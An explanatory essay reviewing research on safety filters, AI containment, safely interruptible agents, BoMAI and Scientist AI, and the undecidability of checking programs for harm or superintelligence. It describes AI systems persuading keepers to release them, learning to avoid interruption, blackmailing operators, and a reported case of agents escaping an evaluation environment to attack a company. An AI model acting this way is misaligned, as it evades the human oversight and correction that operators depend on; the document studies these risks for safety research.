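An invented example shows what "perfect" means here. Six cells lie in a row, and at each step an agent can move one cell left or right or stay put. Cell 6 is failure. Cell 5 is a slope, and an agent that enters it slides into cell 6 whatever it does.

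Oh and colleagues begin with the failure set, the states that the system must never enter. In the example, the only such state is cell 6. They then define the largest set of states from which the system can always avoid failure. We can find this set by working backwards. Every action in cell 5 leads to cell 6, so cell 5 is outside the set. An agent in cell 4 can stay there forever, so cell 4 is in the set, and so are cells 1 to 3. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action might take the system out of this set. Here it changes only a move to the right from cell 4.

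Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step it spends in cell 4, 0.2 for each step in cell 3 and nothing elsewhere. With the perfect filter, it can go to cell 4 and earn 1 per step from then on. A more cautious designer might also block cell 4 because it is next to the slope. That filter would be just as safe, but the agent could earn only 0.2 per step, 80% less in the long run. A filter that blocked only moves into cell 6 would be useless, because by then the agent would already be on the slope.

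The theorem has three parts:

1. Safe learning: whatever policies a learning algorithm tries during training, the filtered system never leaves the safe set.
2. Convergence: an algorithm that reliably settles on a solution in ordinary learning problems of this kind also does so with the filter in place.
3. Optimality: if the system learns a policy that is within some small amount ε of the best possible in the filtered world, then that policy, run through the same filter, is also within ε of the best safe policy in the real world.

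Safe learning follows almost directly from the definitions, because the system starts in the safe set and the filter allows only actions that keep it there.

For the other two parts, Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the world. If the agent tries to move right from cell 4 and the filter substitutes staying put, then in the filtered world "right" is another way to stay in cell 4. The filtered world has fixed rules and bounded rewards, like any ordinary learning problem, so existing proofs of convergence apply, provided their conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold with the filter in place.

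The proof of optimality compares the best value that an agent can obtain from each state in the two worlds. For a system that must stay safe, this value satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × E V(s′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is an average over the possible next states, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the filtered world, the agent can choose any action, but the filter passes every safe action unchanged and turns every unsafe one into a safe one. Choosing the best of all actions there therefore comes to the same thing as choosing the best safe action in the real world. Both worlds have the same equation, and because γ is below 1 the equation has only one solution, so the best values are equal.

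The filter would still be too strict if a policy could leave the set with no chance of failing. Oh and colleagues rule this out by showing that every policy has some chance of failing from any state outside the set. The perfect filter is therefore minimally restrictive when safety requires a zero probability of failure.

### Training with the filter

Training the agent with the filter matters, as the six cells show. Suppose the filter replaces a forbidden move with a step to the left, and the agent has learned elsewhere to always head right. It will bounce between cells 4 and 3, earning an average of 0.6 per step instead of 1. Oh and colleagues mention earlier reports of this "chattering" in control systems. An agent that trains with the filter can learn that it earns more by staying in cell 4.

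Now suppose the filter replaces the forbidden move with staying put. Moving right and staying put then earn the agent the same reward in cell 4, so it may learn to try to move right at every step. This does no harm while the filter is in place, but if someone removes it, the agent enters cell 5 on its next move and then slides into cell 6. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a shield that corrects a learner's choices must likewise stay active after training, because the learned policy may still include unsafe actions. Such a filter can make a system behave safely without giving the system any tendency to avoid danger on its own.

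However, the guarantee does not depend on the agent's intelligence. It covers any sequence of policies because the filter responds only to the current state and the proposed action. As long as the agent's possible moves stay the same, greater intelligence does not help it get past cell 4. This is the theorem's most attractive feature for a safety seed, since many other safety measures rely on the supervisor understanding what the system is doing.

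### Experiments with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated two-wheel-drive robot car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car drove to a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it followed the edge of a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall.

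Neither filter in the experiments was perfect. Oh and colleagues say that exact methods for computing the safe set do not scale beyond six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations had 72 in Goal and 40 in Circle. The researchers instead trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state was, along with a fallback policy for getting the car out of danger. The "value-based" filter relied on the network's estimate. The "rollout-based" filter simulated the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the simulated car stopped safely.

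The first baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC) without a filter, the same learning algorithm that the filtered agents used. Each of its episodes ended as soon as the car broke a safety rule. The second baseline, constrained policy optimization (CPO), is designed to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost of violations within a limit. Oh and colleagues ran each method five times with different random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

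With the rollout-based filter, the car committed no violations on either task in any of the five runs. With the value-based filter, it committed some, but fewer than under either baseline. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle.

The filters did not reduce the final rewards. On Goal, both filtered agents did about as well as unfiltered SAC. CPO was far behind when the allotted training ended, but caught up after much longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster than the others and ended with a significantly higher reward, even when CPO was given extra training. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the agent from wasting time on crashes. But Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield that overwrites actions can slow exploration and make it harder to tell which action earned a reward.

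The count of zero violations covers only the training of the driving policies. Training the fallback policy took another two million steps, at least thirteen times as many as either driving task. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues also tried a range of safety thresholds and kept those with the best combination of high reward and few violations, so its results may somewhat overstate how well it works. Both filters were built before the driving began, so the learning curves understate the total work that filtering requires.

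### The best safe policy may still be a poor one

These tasks also leave out the case that most worries people about restricting an AI, where the dangerous options are the most rewarding. Crashing into a pillar does not help the car reach its goal, and the circle lies entirely inside the wall. An unfiltered agent that learned these tasks perfectly would have little reason to break the rules, so a good filter could not reduce its reward by much.

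The theorem applies even when unsafe behavior earns more reward, but it compares the filtered agent only with the best *safe* policy. Suppose cell 6 gave a reward of 10 per step. An unrestricted agent would cross the slope and collect 10 per step for the rest of the run, while an agent with a perfect filter would still collect 1, which is 90% less.

So a perfect filter does not guarantee that a system can become superintelligent. If people in the same world typically earned 2 per step, no filtered agent could match them, however well it learned. People could earn more than the AI if they were allowed to do something the safety condition forbids it to do, such as use the internet. The designer could then allow superintelligence only by choosing a less demanding safety condition, because no filter that enforced the current condition would give the AI a better option.

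### What happens in an open-ended world

The proof assumes that the failure set is known, that the system starts in the safe set, that the world's rules do not change, and that a perfect filter exists. A seed AI that can rewrite itself might meet some of these assumptions but probably not all.

Designers can specify the failure set exactly for a narrow condition, such as no signal leaving through a port, but nobody can do so for "the system has harmed someone". A filter cannot be designed to avoid a failure that its designers cannot define. The filter also needs the current state as an input, which the theorem assumes is available. That state may include an operator's mistaken belief, which no sensor can detect.

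Starting safely is easier, because a weak seed AI on an isolated computer may well be in a safe state, at least for a narrow safety condition. If designers added the filter only after the system had left the safe set, no policy could guarantee safety from then on.

The world's rules would have to stay fixed as the system gained new abilities. Suppose the agent in the six cells learns to jump two cells at once. A filter designed only for single steps might allow a jump from cell 3 to cell 5. An updated filter can block that jump and still leave cells 1 to 4 open, so keeping the agent safe rules out no more cells than before. But the update has to come before the first jump, and a system that designs its own successors may acquire abilities that nobody thought to include in the filter.

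In principle, designers could avoid updates by treating every possible self-modification as an action and every version of the system as part of the state, so that the rules are fixed from the start. However, the filter would have to recognise which programs could eventually lead to failure, and there are limits on what can be checked about arbitrary programs. The same difficulty affects the assumption that a perfect filter exists. A designer can compute one for a small, fully described machine, but Oh and colleagues provide no method for doing so in an open-ended world. Their learner may begin without knowing how the world works, yet a perfect filter has to be right about what is safe from the first step.

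Requiring zero risk can rule out nearly safe states even in a simple world. Suppose that at each step in cell 4, a gust of wind has a one-in-a-million chance of blowing the agent onto the slope. Staying there for 1,000 steps would carry a total risk of about 0.1%. But cell 4 is no longer in the safe set, so the perfect filter closes it and the agent loses 80% of its reward. If gusts can push the agent to the right from every cell, then no cell is safe and the theorem does not apply. A real AI would probably be in this position under broad conditions, such as never contributing to anyone's death. A narrow condition on a well-built physical barrier would come closer to meeting the theorem's requirements, but engineers would still have to leave events such as hardware faults out of the model to get a risk of exactly zero.

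### When the filter is imperfect

Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying a system with the most permissive safety filter available. Their experiments show that an approximate filter can work well, but they do not prove how much an imperfect one might reduce performance.

If a filter is reliable but too strict, the reasoning in their proof still applies to the smaller set of states that the filter leaves open. The learner can still approach the best policy that the filter permits, and it loses nothing if the best safe policy is among those permitted. The rollout-based filter may reject a safe action because its fallback policy is not skilful enough to recover from it. Any such mistakes did not noticeably reduce the reward in the car's two tasks.

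A small mistake in the filter can cause a large loss. Wrongly closing cell 4 removes only one of the four safe cells, but it reduces the agent's reward by 80% because that cell is the most valuable. If the reward in cell 3 were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the same mistake would reduce the agent's reward by 99%. Wrongly leaving an unsafe cell open, such as cell 5, can be worse, because the filter then no longer prevents failure. A designer who is unsure whether a cell is safe therefore has to weigh an unknown loss of performance against an unknown risk of disaster. The theorem gives no guidance on this choice, because it assumes that the filter makes neither kind of mistake.

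## Can a system be contained and still learn to be highly intelligent?

A safety filter needs a correct account of what is dangerous before the system starts acting. Designers who lack such an account might contain the system instead. They would not have to predict everything it could do outside, as long as it could not get out. But a contained system has less to learn from, and may be less useful to people outside.

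### The leakproof box

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a strict form of containment. Designers would build an AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out, observe it there, and decide later whether to give it access to the real world. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof simulation is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI has to affect people to be useful or interesting to them, and information leaves the simulation as soon as anyone observes it.

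Chalmers thought that a superintelligence would need very little contact with people to get out. It could tell its keepers about the diseases it would cure, or work out from human psychology which messages would persuade them. Even without a direct conversation, a system that had read human texts could behave in ways that made observers want to release it. Designers would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well, including any quirks of the simulation that hint at a designer. He considered such containment hopeless against a superintelligence that wanted to escape, but worth doing with earlier and weaker systems.

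Restricting a system's inputs limits what it can learn, while restricting its outputs limits what its users can obtain from it. An AI could hold a copy of a whole university library but have only one output, a lamp that turns green or red once a day. It could learn whatever the library contains, while its users would get one bit a day. Even so, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one molecule from a list of a million, so within three weeks the users could have a promising drug. By contrast, an AI that can print unlimited text but has seen only chess games has little to learn from. Restricting a system's output therefore need not make it less intelligent, although it does make its intelligence slower to use.

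A simulated world also limits a seed AI's development. Simulating the physics of an entire world would take a great deal of computing power, and no AI inside could run faster than the host machine allowed. Chalmers described a design that needs less computing power because it simulates a simple world and runs the minds separately. But an AI that examined its own body in such a world would not find a brain there, so it could not easily study or improve itself unless the designers gave it special access to its own workings. Without that access, the box would stop the system from becoming superintelligent for a reason unrelated to leaks.

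The box might also be temporary. In *The Singularity* (2012), a reply to commentators on his original article, Chalmers doubted Yampolskiy's view that people should never release a confined AI, even one they have reason to believe is benign. Chalmers thought somebody would probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. If designers use the box only for testing, its main effect on capability is a delay, but the system's safety after release depends on something other than the box.

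### Learning by trying things

Some facts are not recorded anywhere, and a system can learn them only by acting. Reinforcement learners have to explore, that is, take actions whose results they do not yet know. Much of the theory assumes that a learner can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption.

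They considered agents that meet a standard called strong asymptotic optimality. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the agent's expected future reward must approach the best available:

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

Here h is the agent's history, V(h) is the value of continuing with its own policy, and V\*(h) is the value of the best possible policy from there. Both values range from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every future step. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent stuck in a pit it can't escape counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from there. A weaker version of the standard requires only that the gap between V\*(h) and V(h) shrink to zero on average over time.

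Cohen and colleagues prove that this demand is dangerous, though it sounds modest. With probability 1, an agent that meets it will either be destroyed or reach a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction. The same holds for any other event. The proof needs one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", which is that nothing the agent can do leads to near-maximal rewards forever.

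Suppose an agent has pressed a red button 50 times, with poor results, and never presses it again. There is a computable world that matches the real one until the 51st press and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that press, so its experience is the same in both worlds and it cannot tell them apart. In the imaginary world it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something lower, so it is not optimal there and fails the standard, which covers every computable world. An agent that meets the standard must therefore press the button a 51st time, and by the same argument a 52nd. The proof by Cohen and colleagues extends this to every computable course of action, of any length, in any recognisable situation that keeps arising.

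If one of those courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 separate tries, and at most about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

#### What a surviving agent gives up

In this argument, an agent avoids destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction has usually lost many ordinary abilities too. They note that even a pen gives people the means to destroy themselves, as mental hospitals know. But they accept that the word does not suit a chess program, whose inability to destroy itself does not make it worse at chess.

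The chess program is the better comparison for some kinds of containment. If engineers build a box that makes a particular disaster impossible from the start, an agent inside can try every action available to it without causing that disaster. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't imply that the agent has lost any ability its users care about. The theorem is a problem for a system that has to discover the dangers by trial and error.

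Outside such a box, an agent has to leave some things untried to survive with its abilities intact. It gives up the guarantee of becoming optimal in every computable world, but no agent that survived intact could have used that guarantee anyway. People also live without this guarantee. For example, one of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing out.

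AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest Legg–Hutter score, also lacks the guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show why with a simplified learner that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it may give 0 forever. The learner initially assigns a 50% probability to 0 forever. Trying the uncertain action once at the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so exploring is worthwhile. If the learner tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Trying again then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the learner should stick with the safe action. If the uncertain action starts to give 1 at step 1,000, the learner will never find out and will miss half of the reward available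 from then on, although its choice was reasonable given what it knew.

A less drastic alternative is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor, and the probability of deferring falls towards zero as there is less left to learn. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor, provided that it does not plan further and further ahead over time. In a simple test environment where some mistakes were permanent, it outperformed a weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

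This guarantee sets a minimum at the mentor's level but no maximum, so superintelligence is possible but not assured. The mentor must be trustworthy but does not have to be able to explain what is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues point out that a human may never take some very dangerous series of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar. However, Mentee chooses its own actions whenever it is not deferring to the mentor, so it may do something the mentor has never done if it wrongly predicts a high reward for it.

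### An off switch that the system does not learn to avoid

Even if people cannot prevent every dangerous action, they may still be able to interrupt one. Fitting an off switch is easy, but a learning system may learn to avoid interruptions. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky describes this as part of corrigibility, the larger problem of how to build an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

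Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. If the robot counts these shutdowns as part of the job, the average reward for carrying in boxes falls to 0.5 and the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended.

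Orseau and Armstrong's solution has two parts. First, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another one, such as "stop moving", so that it looks to the agent as if it had chosen to stop. Second, the agent has to learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches this optimal policy despite repeated interruptions.

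Some common learning methods already work this way. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it has just taken towards

reward + γ × (value of the *best* next action)

where γ discounts later rewards. A similar method called Sarsa uses the value of the *actual* next action instead. An interruption changes what the agent actually does next, but not which next action is best. Interruptions therefore lower Sarsa's estimates directly, whereas Q-learning still finds the right values as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

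In one example, an agent can stay in state 1 for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to state 2 for a reward of 1 per step. Operators may interrupt it in state 2, which forces it to take an action with a reward of 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If at least half of the interruptions take effect, moving is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in state 1, where nobody can interrupt it, while Q-learning learns to move.

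Q-learning is safely interruptible, but it collects less reward than Sarsa here. It loses reward only while people are interrupting it, and in the limit it learns as much as it would have without interruptions. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When someone interrupts it, it updates its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it.

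#### Would this work for a superintelligence?

Orseau and Armstrong also prove that safe interruptibility is possible for an ideal agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment, in the weaker, average sense. This agent acts on the first hypothesis in a fixed list that fits everything it has seen, and occasionally explores at random. They present it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent will resist being shut down. No computer could run the agent, but the proof shows that an agent can learn to be optimal in a very wide range of worlds without learning to avoid the off switch.

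The proof requires the switch to be slightly unreliable, because an agent that people always interrupted in some situation might never learn about that situation. The agent therefore ignores an interruption with a probability that shrinks over time. For the ideal agent, this probability after *t* steps is 1/log(*t* + 1). With natural logarithms, that is about 7% after a million steps and 5% after a billion. The chance is independent at each step, so pressing the switch again will usually work, but a robot at the edge of a cliff may not have time for a second press. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability could shrink faster.

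The dangers of exploration also remain. The results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent mistakes. The ideal agent can make permanent mistakes, but its definition of optimality does not penalize them. It also explores at random in longer and longer bursts, and someone would have to notice each dangerous burst and interrupt it in time. That is harder if the system understands its situation much better than its operators do.

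Orseau and Armstrong did not determine whether all learning algorithms can be made safely interruptible so easily, and they mention methods that search directly for a policy as an open case. Planned interruptions may need a completely different approach. An agent that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night should finish or pause its work beforehand, rather than act as if it will never be interrupted again.

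### Boxed myopic AI

An off switch deals with harmful behaviour after it has begun. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to remove a system's reason to seek power over the outside world. They accept Chalmers's point that useful information must leave the box. In their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a human operator sits in the box with the computer and carries the information out in memory.

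The procedure is as follows:

1. The operator enters a sealed room and starts an episode, which locks the door. No information can leave the room while the door is closed.
2. BoMAI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. A time limit ensures that every episode ends.
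4. The operator leaves. Nothing more happens until an operator returns and starts another episode.

BoMAI's designers call it myopic because it chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI can earn 0.8 in each. If it persuades the operator to leave after 40 steps and carry out a plan in the outside world, its total is 32 instead of 80, even if the plan gives it control of every computer on Earth. An ordinary reward-maximising agent could use such power to secure its rewards indefinitely, but BoMAI would gain no reward from it.

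#### How intelligent BoMAI becomes

BoMAI keeps many hypotheses about how the world works and acts on the most probable one. In some episodes it hands control to a human mentor, who is not the operator. As with Mentee, the probability of this falls to zero over time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually stays above what the mentor would earn, or as close to it as desired. They call this human-level intelligence because the result holds for any task. However, the benchmark is how well one particular human can earn rewards from one operator in a closed room.

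"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" guarantees only that BoMAI will become about as capable as its mentor, though its proof allows for a superintelligence in the box. The paper expects BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, but describes this as speculation. People probably learn only a small part of what they could from their observations, whereas BoMAI would draw the best possible conclusions from its data. For example, if the operator supplied enough data about cancer, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking treatments even if the mentor was not very good at studying cancer.

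#### A false belief about rewards

BoMAI has no reason to seek power outside the room if it understands how its rewards work. But it has to learn how they work from observations that may fit more than one explanation. Its reward could be the number that the operator enters, or it could be whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If BoMAI believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the memory.

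Cohen and colleagues discourage such beliefs by giving each hypothesis a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the hypothesis uses to predict what happens during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, each extra cell halves the weight. Between episodes, a hypothesis can use unlimited memory. A model in which the outside world doesn't change during an episode can do most of its computation between episodes, but a model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which should take more memory.

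Cohen and colleagues then prove that, for a small enough β, BoMAI will very probably reach a point after which it always acts on a harmless hypothesis. They call such an agent "asymptotically unambitious".

A stricter penalty may also make BoMAI slower to learn. Suppose the true hypothesis needs 1,000 memory cells and a cruder one needs none. If they are otherwise equally likely, BoMAI needs 1,000 bits of evidence to prefer the true hypothesis when β = 0.5, and about 6,600 bits when β = 0.01. The proof still shows that BoMAI reaches the mentor's level in the limit, because it will eventually see enough evidence, but it does not establish how long this will take.

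#### Questionable assumptions

The intelligence result assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the correct description of the world. Guaranteeing this requires a set of hypotheses too large for any real computer to handle. Cohen and colleagues admit that BoMAI is "wildly intractable", but hope the design will be useful once someone finds a practical way to approximate general intelligence.

The safety result assumes that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous hypothesis uses more memory than the true one. This is plausible, because modelling a room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone, but nobody has proved it. Cohen and colleagues report that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard of learning tasks. This supports the general idea, but those agents did not have to model a human operator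 or a world outside the room.

Containment also depends on physical assumptions. The room has to block every route by which information could leave, but Cohen and colleagues can design it only against known routes. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Finally, the guarantee only holds eventually, and a catastrophe before then would be just as bad. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor could also demonstrate this repeatedly during training. The argument is reasonable, but the theorem does not cover this early period, which matters most for a safety seed.

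#### What the operator can get out of the room

BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues consider a convincing but wrong answer a relatively safe failure, because people can discover the mistake and try again. For example, a team of operators could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its previous proposal and gradually become better judges.

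"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards, and it would have no reason to prevent the damage afterwards. The paper replies that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This works against an open threat, but less well if the operator carries out a harmful instruction without recognising it, because BoMAI's indifference to the outside world gives it no reason to protect that world.

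The short episodes also limit BoMAI's usefulness. A clinical trial takes years, but the operator has to reward a proposed treatment before leaving the room. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to propose the treatment that looks best to the operator that day. It can learn from trial results the operator brings in later, but it has no incentive to suggest a trial for the sake of results that will be useful in a future episode. This kind of containment may leave the system's understanding largely intact but require its users to do all the long-term planning.

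### Restricting agency instead of knowledge

BoMAI still pursues rewards, though only within a room. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would try only to understand the world, without pursuing any goals in it. They define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and argue that most of the danger comes from combining agency with superhuman ability.

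A Scientist AI has two parts. The first, a world model, generates theories that explain the available data. The second answers questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. Since several theories may fit the data, the system is meant to keep track of its uncertainty instead of committing to one. It could also model people who lie or agents that seek power, and predict their behaviour without acting like them.

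Bengio and colleagues claim that such a system could design experiments without being an agent. Suppose, for example, that two theories of a disease are equally likely. Both predict that drug A has a 90% chance of working, so testing it would not help decide between them. For drug B, one theory predicts a 90% chance and the other 10%. A single trial of drug B would provide about 0.53 bits of information, roughly half the 1 bit needed to settle the question. A system that only reports probabilities can supply all the numbers in this calculation, and people can then decide whether to run the trial.

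They also propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause various kinds of harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. This could help with broad safety conditions such as "never contribute to anyone's death", for which designers cannot list the dangerous states in advance. The filter would be imperfect because the estimates could be wrong.

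#### Can a system predict without influencing?

Predictions can affect the events they describe. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system with a hidden preference for some outcome could use its forecasts to bring that outcome about.

Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imaginary world where it did not exist or had no effect on anything else. Its answer could not come true merely because people had heard it. This loses some information. A forecast about a bank, for example, would describe a world in which the bank's customers never heard the forecast, but the system's users live in a world where those customers may have heard it. The difference hardly matters for a question about the structure of a protein.

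They also want to fix the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the real world, so that training cannot reward it for changing anything there. The objective would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution, making it both more accurate and safer. If this is right, this kind of system would avoid the usual conflict between safety and capability. They cite experiments in which current AI systems, by contrast, became more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

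Besides a unique solution, the claim requires that this solution be safe and that training get close enough to it in the cases that matter. Two systems could have the same average error even if one is slightly wrong about everything and the other is badly wrong about a few dangerous questions. Bengio and colleagues say they argue for their research plan without equations, so it does not offer the kind of guarantee that the proofs about BoMAI provide.

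#### Does intelligence survive without agency?

The answer depends partly on the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent by the rewards its actions earn, so a system that did not act to earn reward would score poorly however much it understood. If superintelligence means being much better than people at explaining, predicting and answering questions, a Scientist AI could qualify. It is less clear whether it could if the definition covers virtually all domains of interest, since these might include running a company or negotiating a treaty. A Scientist AI could advise someone doing these things, but then the human would be part of the system performing the task.

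Learning from observation alone is another limitation. If people who take a certain vitamin live longer, the data may not show whether the vitamin is the cause, because healthier people may be more likely to take it. An experiment can settle the question, but in this design people would have to run it or at least approve it, so the system's knowledge of such matters could grow only as fast as they did so. The system would also rely on people to judge which experiments were too dangerous, much as Mentee relies on its mentor.

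In 2010, Chalmers raised broader doubts about AIs that answer questions but have no goals of their own. He thought they might not be feasible, that any intelligence explosion involving them would be limited, and that the approach would probably be unstable because others would eventually build autonomous systems. He still saw a case for building the limited systems first. Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for the agents that others build, but this helps only if those builders agree to use it.

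It may also be easy to turn a good predictor into an agent. A user could ask for the probability that each of 1,000 plans would make a company the richest in the world, carry out the most promising plan, and then repeat the process. A short program could do the same without a human. The Scientist AI would still only answer questions, but the combined system would pursue a goal using all of the Scientist AI's knowledge. To prevent this, the Scientist AI's owners would have to control who could ask questions and which other software could use the answers. This is another form of containment, and the answers would still have to get out for the system to be useful.

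Bengio and colleagues hope that researchers will use a Scientist AI to help build superintelligent systems more safely. It might, for example, predict how a proposed design would behave before anyone ran it. Unlike a seed AI, the Scientist AI would not have to rewrite itself, because people would decide which of its suggestions to adopt. They would also have to decide whether the next system should be an agent.

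## Can anyone prove in advance that a restricted system is safe and can still become superintelligent?

No method of checking code before it runs can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program will ever cause harm or whether it can become superintelligent. Designers may still be able to prove something about one particular restricted AI, but proving that it is safe and proving that it is capable are very different tasks.

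### The halting problem

A program that counts to ten halts, while one that counts upwards without limit runs forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

To see why, suppose someone had written a halting checker that was always right. They could then write a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the prediction is that the program will halt, and halts if the prediction is that it will loop. When Contrary is given its own text, the prediction is about Contrary itself, and Contrary does the opposite. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

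Running a program can show that it halts, but can't show that it never halts, because a program that has run for a year may still halt tomorrow.

### No general test for harm or for superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to show that no perfect harm checker exists. For any program T and input I, they define a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and, if T finishes, carries out a procedure that harms people. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if and only if T halts on I. Anyone with a perfect harm checker could use it on the text of HaltHarm, without running the program, to learn whether T halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

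The same method works for many other properties. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide such a property for every program. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 1,000 characters, which a checker can easily determine.

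Alfonseca and colleagues mention "displays superintelligence" as one of their properties, and conclude that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The standard proof of Rice's theorem, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out in an appendix, shows why. Given a superintelligent program S, any program T and any input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I and then behaves exactly like S. The new program is superintelligent if T halts on I, and otherwise it never produces any output. A perfect test for superintelligence would therefore also solve the halting problem.

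This remark matters more for a safety seed than the result about harm alone, because designers want a system that is both safe and able to become superintelligent, and there is no general test for either property.

However, the argument has to assume that some program S is superintelligent. If no program could be superintelligent, a checker that always answered "no" would never be wrong. Rice's theorem therefore gives no reason to think that superintelligence is impossible, with or without a restriction.

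### What a finite record can show

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that no kind of evidence that a machine can check in a finite time lets a gatekeeper confirm the safety of every safe program. One of his rules is that a program must never open a safe. A record of the run can prove that the program has broken this rule, but it can't prove that the program never will, because the program could always open the safe at the next step.

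Secrecy is even harder to check. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. If its report for one memo is shorter, the program may have leaked information about the memo, or it may not have published the rest yet. So a gatekeeper can't always confirm even that the program broke the rule.

If superintelligence is defined by a fixed exam, such as solving 10,000 hard research problems within a year, examiners can confirm it by running the system for a year and marking its answers. But the designers wanted to know before running it, and a seed AI that fails the exam this year might pass it in ten years. A system could also pass while working in the background on a puzzle whose solution would make it open the safe. That system is safe only if the puzzle has no solution, so no method can confirm in every case that a system is both safe and superintelligent.

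Using AI to improve the checker does not remove this limit. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) consider a checker that uses a statistical model to guess where a program might fail. If the checker tries a limited number of guesses and then declares the program safe, it will be wrong about infinitely many programs, however good the guesses are. Kang and Kim connect this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke out of an evaluation environment at OpenAI and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI said that it had tested and validated the environment, but that the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

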